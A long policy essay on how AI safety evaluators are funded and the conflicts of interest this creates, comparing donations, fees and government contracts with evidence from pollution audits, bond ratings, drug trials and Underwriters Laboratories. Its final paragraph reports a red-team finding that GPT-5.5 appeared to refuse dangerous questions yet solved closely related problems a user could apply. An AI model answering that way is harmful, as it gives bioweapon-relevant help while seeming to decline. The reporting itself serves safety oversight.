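METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models). Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could put shares into a donor-advised fund and recommend a gift from there. In its 2025 appeal, METR had said it was open to gifts from developers' employees if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. It listed this among its conflicting incentives.

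The old limit was weak because an evaluator that gets 40 per cent of its income from people who own shares in the companies it tests would have to dismiss much of its staff if it lost that money. But the new rule may be expensive, since it rules out gifts from many of the people who recently became rich from AI. A ban on employees' gifts also doesn't by itself cover gifts from investors or from former employees who kept their shares.

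The main weakness of donations is that they do not grow with the amount of testing to be done. If developers release twice as many models, an evaluator that charges fees can charge for the extra tests, while METR has to persuade its donors that the extra work matters. Donors can also be slow because there is a shortage of grantmakers.

### Apollo Research and the case for fees

Apollo Research wants testing to become an established industry in which evaluators earn a proper living. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a client stay out of that client's evaluation.

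These rules allow developers to pay evaluators a fee but not to give them a gift. An outsider can ask what the developer bought with a fee and whether the price was reasonable. A grant from the same company might be a reward for a friendly report, and it would be difficult to show otherwise. However, a "fair market price" is hard to establish when there are so few evaluators and buyers.

The ban on payment by result also does not solve the problem of repeat business. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and the evaluator thinks a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. The harsh report would reduce its expected income next year by $300,000, even though this year's contract pays the same whatever it finds. An accountant with hundreds of clients loses little income if one leaves, but an AI evaluator has few potential clients because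 only a handful of companies build frontier models. Researchers have studied how much this pressure changes inspectors' findings in other industries.

Apollo began on donations. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes a grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023, and Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) still invited more donations. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders (Apollo Research, 2026). It had previously worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations on a project's behalf.

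Apollo gave two main reasons. Demand for its evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a non-profit. It also thought that safety research needed to become much larger, and that a company could grow more easily. In 2026, Apollo put six evaluators on a four-month pilot with OpenAI. If they worked full-time, the pilot took two person-years, which would cost roughly $930,000 at AVERI's rate. Few donors would want to pay that for every developer several times a year.

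When Apollo Research changed from a non-profit to a company, the new company acquired research that donors had helped to pay for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the non-profit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. Without the payment, investors would have received the research for nothing. Apollo had also told foundations that it might become a company, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

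To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three current board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats in either case, so the other directors could outvote them.

The investors' money is mainly for a separate product team, which is building software to monitor AI agents. None of the investors Apollo names is a frontier developer, which fits its rule on investments. However, the team is focusing on companies that build or use the most advanced agents, so a developer could buy both testing and software from Apollo. A harsh report might then lose Apollo both contracts. Apollo could also be biased in the other direction, because a frightening report about AI agents would help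 it sell monitoring software. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and some of its research, and donors to either should now ask how Apollo keeps that work separate from sales.

### Charging some clients, or charging up to a limit

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It states in every public report whether the company paid. No payment may depend on the findings, and no developer may control SecureBio's research. Its principles build on AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators wrote.

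Charging only enough to cover costs leaves the evaluator no profit to protect, but it still has to pay its staff if the client leaves. Disclosing who paid for each assessment is more useful because, with enough reports, readers could check whether the paid ones are milder. That comparison would be rough because SecureBio doesn't choose at random whom to charge. Fee disclosures can also miss larger ties, such as the OpenAI Foundation's grant to another part of SecureBio, so it matters that SecureBio promises to disclose other relevant conflicts.

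FAR.AI combines donations with fees. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical because it does not want to subsidise private companies. Epoch AI gives the same reason for charging at least as much as industry consultants. The risk of subsidy is a serious objection to donor-funded testing, because a donor who pays for a test the company would have bought anyway has in effect given the company money. The objection is weaker when the company would not have bought the test, or would have kept the results to itself.

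FAR.AI limits what it earns from developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. Losing all of these clients would therefore hurt it but not ruin it. But FAR.AI must also raise at least nine dollars elsewhere for every dollar it earns from developers. If it received $9 million from donors and governments, it could do at most $1 million of paid work for developers, however many models they wanted tested.

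Paid work can also be less useful to the public. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that are not confidential and has turned down contracts that restricted that right, but it often signs non-disclosure agreements that prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. It will not sign agreements that limit what it can say about released models.

An evaluator can have a stake in AI companies without selling them anything. Epoch invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would gain value if AI advances quickly, which is also when its research would matter most. This is sensible financial planning, and one Epoch report would hardly change the value of such a portfolio. But the portfolio might include shares in Google's parent company, and Epoch has been paid to evaluate Google's models.

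### Government contracts

In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats. It is part of a consortium led by FAR.AI that won a tender for technical help with AI safety. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests for the Commission, write new ones where there are gaps, check their quality and compare models with human experts. SecureBio had earlier won an award from CAISI in the United States for similar work. METR also has a contract with the AI Office, for advice on assessing whether people could lose control of AI, but the contract supplies only a small part of METR's income.

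A regulator has a reason to want accurate results, and a developer cannot cancel a tester's contract with the regulator. A three-year contract also makes it easier to hire people than a series of short grants. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, which no donor can do.

However, a government tender fixes the work in advance, much as a restricted grant does. Elections and budget cuts can change what an agency wants. A government may also prefer not to embarrass a company it considers important to the national economy.

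Contractors can have conflicts too. FAR.AI and SecureBio help the EU assess developers and may also take fees from those developers. Epoch advises the AI Office and also works for developers. A few organisations have most of the relevant skills, so a ban on working for both sides might leave the AI Office without good advisers. Disclosure and a limit like FAR.AI's seem more practical for now.

### AVERI and other possible buyers

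AVERI allows some gifts that METR refuses. It takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts API credits, which give it free use of their models through a programming interface, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered such credits. Former employees of frontier companies may give money, as may current employees who are not executives. No donor provides more than half of the total.

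Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some of them probably do, and refusing their money would turn away people who could support closer scrutiny of their own employers. But they may also own shares that would fall in value if an audit went badly. That risk is smaller for AVERI than for METR because AVERI plans only a few pilot audits and is mainly a think tank that works out how audits should be done. Its advice on how strict audits should be could still cost developers a lot of money.

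Brundage hopes donors will not have to pay for audits indefinitely. Large companies might demand an audit before buying an AI system, investors might want one before putting in billions, and insurers might refuse to cover a developer without one. An insurer is a promising buyer because it loses money if the auditor misses a problem. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has already donated to AVERI. It also writes standards for AI and wants auditors to check whether companies follow them, so it has a commercial interest in more auditing.

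However, an insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover. A catastrophe could do far more damage than the insurer could pay for, and the insurer has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what would bankrupt it. Brundage also sees a risk that auditors will produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit.

### How the options compare

| Main source of money | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the relationship | Pressure that remains |
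|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations (METR) | Foundations and individuals | Donors choose whom to support; developers choose whom to let in | Donors can stop giving; developers can withdraw access | Keeping donors interested and developers cooperative |
| Market fees (Apollo Research) | The developer | The developer | The developer | Winning the next contract, and selling software to the same companies |
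| Costs only, for some tests (SecureBio) | The developer or donors | Usually the developer | The developer | Paying staff if a client leaves |
| Fees up to a limit (FAR.AI) | Mostly donors and governments | The developer, for paid work | The developer, for paid work | Confidentiality agreements, and raising nine dollars for each dollar of fees |
| Government contract (SecureBio) | Taxpayers | The agency | The agency | Political priorities, and work for developers on the side |
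| An insurer's requirement | The insurer or the developer | Whichever of them the insurer allows to choose | The insurer or the developer | Ignoring harm that the policy does not cover |

### Free access is also a payment

METR takes no money from developers, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of a model. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model for testing, but free AI for everyday engineering is closer to a gift, because METR could use its donors' money to buy the same thing from any company.

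The arrangement between METR and Anthropic has since become closer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the six employees company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial conditions, but it is harder to see how a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, could be operationally independent.

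METR has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any company could have withdrawn unannounced before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

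METR says that its need for good relationships with companies led it to let them withdraw silently, and also affected how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Leaving out a doubtful claim is often good practice. The option to withdraw silently is more worrying, because a company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to use it. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer rules on disclosure in future assessments.

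Later in the year, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, which is valuable, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Anthropic could redact the evidence because it controlled the information, and it could have done the same to an evaluator that charged fees.

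Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent or large enough to hold Anthropic to account, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. More donations could pay for more staff, and METR could move to another office. But Anthropic could still end METR's access, and that might also hurt METR's fundraising, since donors presumably support it partly because companies give it access.

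A funder can reduce this dependence by paying for ordinary computing, so that an evaluator asks developers only for things nobody else can supply. Rules can help evaluators get those things. Kahn notes that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for developers to give external evaluators free access. A developer that follows the code can no longer treat free access as a favour, but it may still be able to choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient.

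## What other industries show about paying for inspection

METR's ban on developers' money and FAR.AI's limit on fees are both based on the assumption that an inspector's findings depend partly on who pays. Economists and medical researchers have examined this assumption in industries with far more inspections than AI. Findings often do depend on who pays, but they also depend on who chooses the inspector and whether anyone checks the work.

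### A trial with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Traditionally the factory hired and paid the auditor, who sent the report to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

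The audit system still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

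Together with the regulator, the economists chose 473 factories around two cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
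- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some factories under the old rules, so that the economists could compare the auditors' readings with better ones in both groups. These are the results for airborne particles, where "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it:

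| Share of particle readings | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New rules, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent, though the table shows that some auditors still invented readings.

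Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, which helps rule out the possibility that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors. When the economists compared each firm with itself over the whole trial, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules. Because the same firms told the truth more often when the arrangement rewarded it, a funder of AI testing should worry about an evaluator's contracts even if it knows and trusts the staff.

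About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. A few extremely dirty factories strongly influenced the average, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

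Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest AI testing may likewise do little to change a developer's behaviour unless a bad result has consequences.

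### Which of the four changes mattered?

The economists made the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately, so the trial cannot show that central payment alone would have worked. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But this comparison relies on timing rather than random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

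Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the factory still picks the auditor, lenient auditors will get more work. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody repeats their measurements, they can keep the fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the factory. A donor who pays AI evaluators from a neutral fund has copied only part of one of the four changes, and the developer can still choose which evaluator to let in.

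Gujarat's regulator adopted a different combination. 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks by academics in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor. Factories still pay, as J-PAL explains, but the price is fixed, so they can no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to pay for their own tests, but the trial measured a version with a central pool, so it cannot show how well the cheaper version Gujarat adopted works.

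Copying the full set of reforms in AI would be difficult. A factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet about three in ten factories in the trial submitted nothing in a given year. AI developers mostly give evaluators access voluntarily, so a developer could refuse whichever evaluator the lottery picked. A lottery would need legal backing, or at least a commitment from developers before they knew the result.

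A lottery would also work less well for AI testing than it did in Gujarat because there are too few evaluators. Gujarat's trial began with 42 audit firms. If only three evaluators can run a particular biology test, a developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing its favourite, and each evaluator knows it will soon test the same developers again.

Re-checking is a harder problem. An auditor and an engineering college can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two evaluators can get different scores from the same model, without either making a mistake, if they run the test under different conditions. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be unfair until they agree on how to repeat a measurement. The EvalEval Coalition's common format would help.

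A donor could start with models already on sale, which evaluators can usually test without special permission. The donor could pay a second group to repeat a random fifth of the published tests and publish both scores. Evaluators would then know that someone might check their work, though this would not cover unreleased models, where access matters most. The Gujarat reforms cost roughly $1,300 per factory, against estimated benefits of $7,300, although the economists call both numbers tentative.

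### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Companies borrow money by selling bonds, and rating agencies grade the bonds by how likely the company is to repay. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between these dates as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged the companies, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P made the same change, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy could not easily explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

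The increase was small. In a summary of their study, Jiang and colleagues put it at about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered a company's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees, or whose lower credit quality gave the company more reason to want a better grade. If S&P had merely changed its method, ratings should have risen more evenly across bonds.

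By analogy, the AI reports most worth checking are those that come from a large contract and find a model only just safe enough to release. A small shift in the findings could change the release decision in these cases, and nobody would notice the shift by reading one report.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Compared with agencies that charged investors, agencies that began charging companies became better and quicker at predicting which companies would fail to repay. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to precede higher profits. The paper's explanation is that a company with a contract shares more private information with the agency, so some ratings may have gone up because the agency had learned good news about the company.

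The two studies are partly compatible, since an agency can be both better informed about its clients and too lenient with them. The benefit of private information is relevant to AI because evaluators depend heavily on what developers show them. But evaluators can get this information without being paid by developers. METR, for example, has received unusually deep access to Anthropic without charging a fee.

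The disagreement also shows the value of checking ratings against later outcomes. Economists can compare a company's bond rating with whether it later defaulted. If an evaluator says a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, and no attack follows, the evaluator may have been right or the world may have been lucky. Accidents provide some feedback, but they are rarer than bond defaults, so it would take much longer to find out whether paid AI evaluators were too lenient or just better informed.

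### Donors and owners can cause bias too

Ratings can still be biased when the people who use them pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which business students acted as rating analysts. The researchers told some students that an important client would profit if the rated company did well, and others that the client had bet against it. The first group gave higher ratings and the second gave lower ones. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

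Students are not professional analysts, but real rating agencies can learn what their clients want. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, partly because it had falsely declared that it did not know its clients' positions. Its founder, who was also its main analyst, had received such information in at least three cases.

A foundation that gives money because it thinks AI is extremely dangerous is in some ways like the client who has bet against the company. Alarming results support its view and may help it raise money, and evaluators know this because foundations publish their opinions. Donations therefore remove a pressure to reassure but may add a pressure to alarm. The experiment suggests that expert readers help, so a donor should want the reports it pays for to give sceptics enough detail to challenge them.

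Ownership can have a similar effect. After Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 per cent of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which those two firms had important investments. Apollo Research does not accept investment from developers it evaluates, but that rule alone would not exclude an investor with a large stake in one of them.

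In another study, described by Penn State, Sam Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues argue that a good reputation is too valuable for rating agencies to lose, so they act responsibly even though the companies they rate pay them. Smeal Magazine's *Does Reputation Matter to Rating Agencies?* reports that three agencies do at least 95 per cent of corporate bond rating. AI testing is also a small field, so one dishonest report could ruin an evaluator. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in concentrated markets, but point out that it has not kept reporting reliable in the United States without regulation. Reputation also works only if people eventually find out that a report was wrong.

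### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on payment and results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

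The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harm. Their combined estimate was so imprecise that sponsored studies could have been anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results on harm.

Sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the standard checks of method, and did better on blinding, which means hiding who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Someone who judges an AI evaluation by how professional its methods section looks could therefore miss the bias.

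In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) found that psychiatric drugs looked substantially more effective in trials paid for by their own manufacturers. Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies sponsor trials of drugs that really are better. Unpublished trials were an important part of the explanation, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials before they begin may help.

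AI testing has the same weakness. Suppose a developer orders five private tests and lets the evaluators publish the two best results. Both reports can be accurate and still mislead readers. If the planned tests were listed publicly, readers could see that three results were missing. Donors can require such a list for tests they fund, but they cannot make a developer list the tests it buys elsewhere.

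However, careless work has a different effect in AI. A sloppy drug trial often misses a real benefit, which hurts the company that paid for it. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer usually hopes the evaluator will find nothing, and an evaluator can find nothing by giving up early, without falsifying any data. So readers need to know how many hours the evaluator spent, how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

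A funder's control over publication may matter as well as its money. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covered 82 sponsored trials. The findings favoured the drug in 81 per cent of those where the funder owned the data and publication rights, compared with 63 per cent of the others. With so few trials, part of that gap may be due to chance, and funders may keep tighter control over trials of drugs they expect to succeed.

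Adding other funders may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. Results were about equally favourable whether or not a trial had made its statistical plan available (89 and 88 per cent). This is a reason not to expect too much from published plans alone, but it doesn't refute Oostrom, because highly cited trials are an unusual group.

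*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing plans for medical trials, also counts free drugs, equipment and statistical help as indirect financial support. By that definition, the free tokens that METR and AVERI accept are funding from developers.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Zaremba presents Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a model for AI testing. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, was a young engineer who had inspected electrical equipment at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. In 1894 he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says he had modest support from two regional organisations of fire insurers.

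Insurers wanted accurate results because they could lose money on every insured building that used a dangerous switch Merrill had approved. If he rejected a safe switch, most of the cost fell on the manufacturer, so insurers might have preferred him to be too strict. But they had little reason to want him to approve dangerous ones. Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn from experience which products caused them.

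UL soon did much more than test samples. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill said that 60 per cent of UL's work then took place outside the laboratories. Inspectors visited about 1,000 factories and allowed UL's label only on goods that matched the approved sample. In some industries they also collected products that had been in use for months or years and tested them again. Merrill said that relying on a test of one sample was unfair to both the maker and the user.

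This applies to AI because developers often update a model after release or connect it to new tools. A donor who pays for a single test before release may learn little about the product people are using a year later. Merrill's inspectors could take a fuse off the production line and compare it with the sample, but an AI evaluator generally cannot confirm that the model the public is using is the one it tested unless the developer helps.

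Manufacturers' money became important later. UL started its label service in 1906, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, and used 40 million labels in the year before Merrill's speech. By 1997 it had sales of $351.5 million and relied on testing and service fees from clients, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. In 2012 a for-profit company took over the testing and certification business.

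UL therefore ended up with roughly the same source of income as the auditors in Gujarat but a much better reputation. One likely reason is that UL had so many clients that it could afford to lose one. Another is that a label was useful to a manufacturer only while insurers and buyers trusted it. In Gujarat, factories needed a report for a regulator that expected it to be inaccurate and barely reviewed it.

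The history of UL is weaker evidence than the other cases, since much of it comes from UL itself and there is no comparison with a similar laboratory that had different funders. It still suggests that donors who pay to start an AI testing body should ask early on who will later insist on seeing its results. An AI evaluator has so few clients that it can hardly risk losing one, and insurers have much less experience of AI accidents than they had of fires. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, also has a different interest from the insurers who backed Merrill.

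### Measuring the effect in AI

None of these studies examined AI evaluators, and a study that did would need many reports. Suppose half of donor-funded reports favour the developer, and payment by developers raises that share to 64 per cent, as in the drug example. Researchers would need roughly 200 reports of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to allow for developers choosing to pay for tests they expected to pass.

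The bond study suggests a cheaper design. If an evaluator paid by developers and one paid by donors regularly tested the same models, researchers could see whether the gap between their results changed when either evaluator changed its source of income. Apollo Research's conversion into a company is such a change, although it was already charging developers fees. A donor could make these comparisons possible by paying several evaluators, year after year, to run the same tests on each major released model and to state who else pays them.

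## When the money comes from AI companies

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, so it could lose money when a dangerous model fails a test. The fire insurers who backed Underwriters Laboratories had the opposite incentive, because they lost money when a dangerous product passed. Other new donors to AI safety are Anthropic or OpenAI employees who own shares in their employer. Together, the foundation and these employees could pay for much more testing than the field can afford today, so an evaluator that refuses their money gives up a large source of funding.

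### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and controls

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It reorganised in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's initial stake at 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

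The Foundation's percentage has probably slipped a little since then, because OpenAI has sold new shares. LongPort's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes an unconfirmed shareholder list from spring 2026 that gives the Foundation 25.8 per cent. But the stake has grown in dollars. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation had $140.2 billion in shares at the end of 2025, plus rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) describes a reported November funding round that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, 25.8 per cent of the company would be worth about $320 billion.

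The Foundation's rights to further shares come from a warrant, a contract that lets its holder obtain shares later at a set price. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price goes above that level. If the price has only tripled by then, the warrant is worth nothing, just as if OpenAI had collapsed. The warrant therefore gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer gambles, even though it is a charity concerned with safety.

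The Foundation also controls the company. It appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace any of them at any time, through special rights that no other shareholder has. But in June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also voted on the company's board, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so the people with the power to overrule that board were mostly its own members. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

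OpenAI had promised that a second Foundation director would move to a position like Kolter's within a year of the reorganisation. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on making AI systems behave as people intend from 2017 to 2021 and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. He is the second Foundation director without a company vote, but because he is new to the board, none of the other seven had to give up their company votes.

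Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and which oversees safety across OpenAI. The committee reviews models and can require fixes or delays before a release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). At least two of its other members, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, were voting members of the company's board in June. Through the committee, the Foundation can hold back an unreleased model if an evaluator finds that it helps people make weapons. Other funders of testing lack this power, and most could only publicise the finding.

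Christiano remains a senior adviser at CAISI but will take no part in its model evaluations or any matter involving OpenAI. This deals with an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means a government testing body can no longer use one of its best-known specialists for testing.

### A conflict built into the endowment

The OpenAI Foundation's resources depend on the company's long-term value, which creates a conflict of interest when the Foundation funds organisations that test OpenAI's models. OpenAI presents this link as a strength of the new structure, and for medical research it is, because a more valuable OpenAI means more money for curing diseases. At the November valuation, a 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $3.2 billion, roughly 25 times the $130 million in resilience grants that Zaremba announced. Few test reports would lower the company's value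 by that much, but one that delayed a major model by several months might.

A long-term owner also has a reason to want accurate tests. If a model caused a disaster, lawsuits and new laws could cost OpenAI far more than a delay would. But a private warning would protect the Foundation's investment at least as well as a public report, so its financial interest is in finding out about flaws and keeping them quiet, even though everyone else needs to know about them.

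The Foundation could reduce its conflict of interest by selling shares and buying other investments. It would not necessarily lose the power to appoint OpenAI's directors, because its control comes from special rights. But large sales are difficult while OpenAI remains a private company, and Inside Philanthropy describes the endowment as a single, illiquid stake.

The people who choose the grants have their own ties to OpenAI. Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded the company, and most of the directors who receive the programme's recommendations also vote at the company. In June 2026 the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition formed to scrutinise OpenAI's restructuring, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation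 Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported. A grant to SecureBio is some evidence against that description, because the Foundation's staff wanted protection for the testers too.

### SecureBio's $17.2 million grant

SecureBio has two divisions. Detection looks for new germs in wastewater and nasal swabs, and the AI division tests whether models from many companies, including OpenAI, could help someone cause an outbreak. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation granted Detection $17.2 million, mainly for a year's work on spotting outbreaks faster. The grant is about 23 times what SecureBio received in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

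The talks began in May 2025 with a policy specialist who then worked at OpenAI. When the Detection employee handling the talks told colleagues about the first call, they mainly responded that OpenAI could start by not making models that help attackers. He thought this was largely fair, but other companies were also advancing quickly, so the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped. The policy specialist and Zaremba later moved from the company to the Foundation, where SecureBio kept negotiating with them. So although the grant came from a charity, it grew out of a relationship with the company.

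SecureBio states that the grant can fund only Detection and does not limit what any part of the organisation can research, publish or say. The AI division has its own leadership, budget and deliverables, and its policy is to judge models solely on their merits. The Foundation's staff said they did not want to influence the AI division's work, and asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

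These protections are sensible, but both divisions still belong to one organisation. If the Foundation ended its support, SecureBio might have to lay off staff, and the leaders of the whole organisation would have to deal with the loss. A restricted grant can also help the other division indirectly. Suppose SecureBio had planned to spend $1 million of unrestricted donations on Detection. Once the Foundation covers that work, SecureBio can spend the $1 million on testing models instead. Separate budgets prevent this only if nobody moves unrestricted money between them.

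The arrangement faced its first real test in April 2026, while the Foundation was still deciding on the grant. The two sides had been working on it for months, and the signals were very positive. The AI division, whose leaders knew about the application, was examining OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several sets of dangerous questions, the model appeared to refuse but then solved a closely related problem whose solution a user could easily apply to the original question, so the refusals gave hardly any protection. SecureBio published this finding along with other concerns, and the Foundation later approved the grant anyway.

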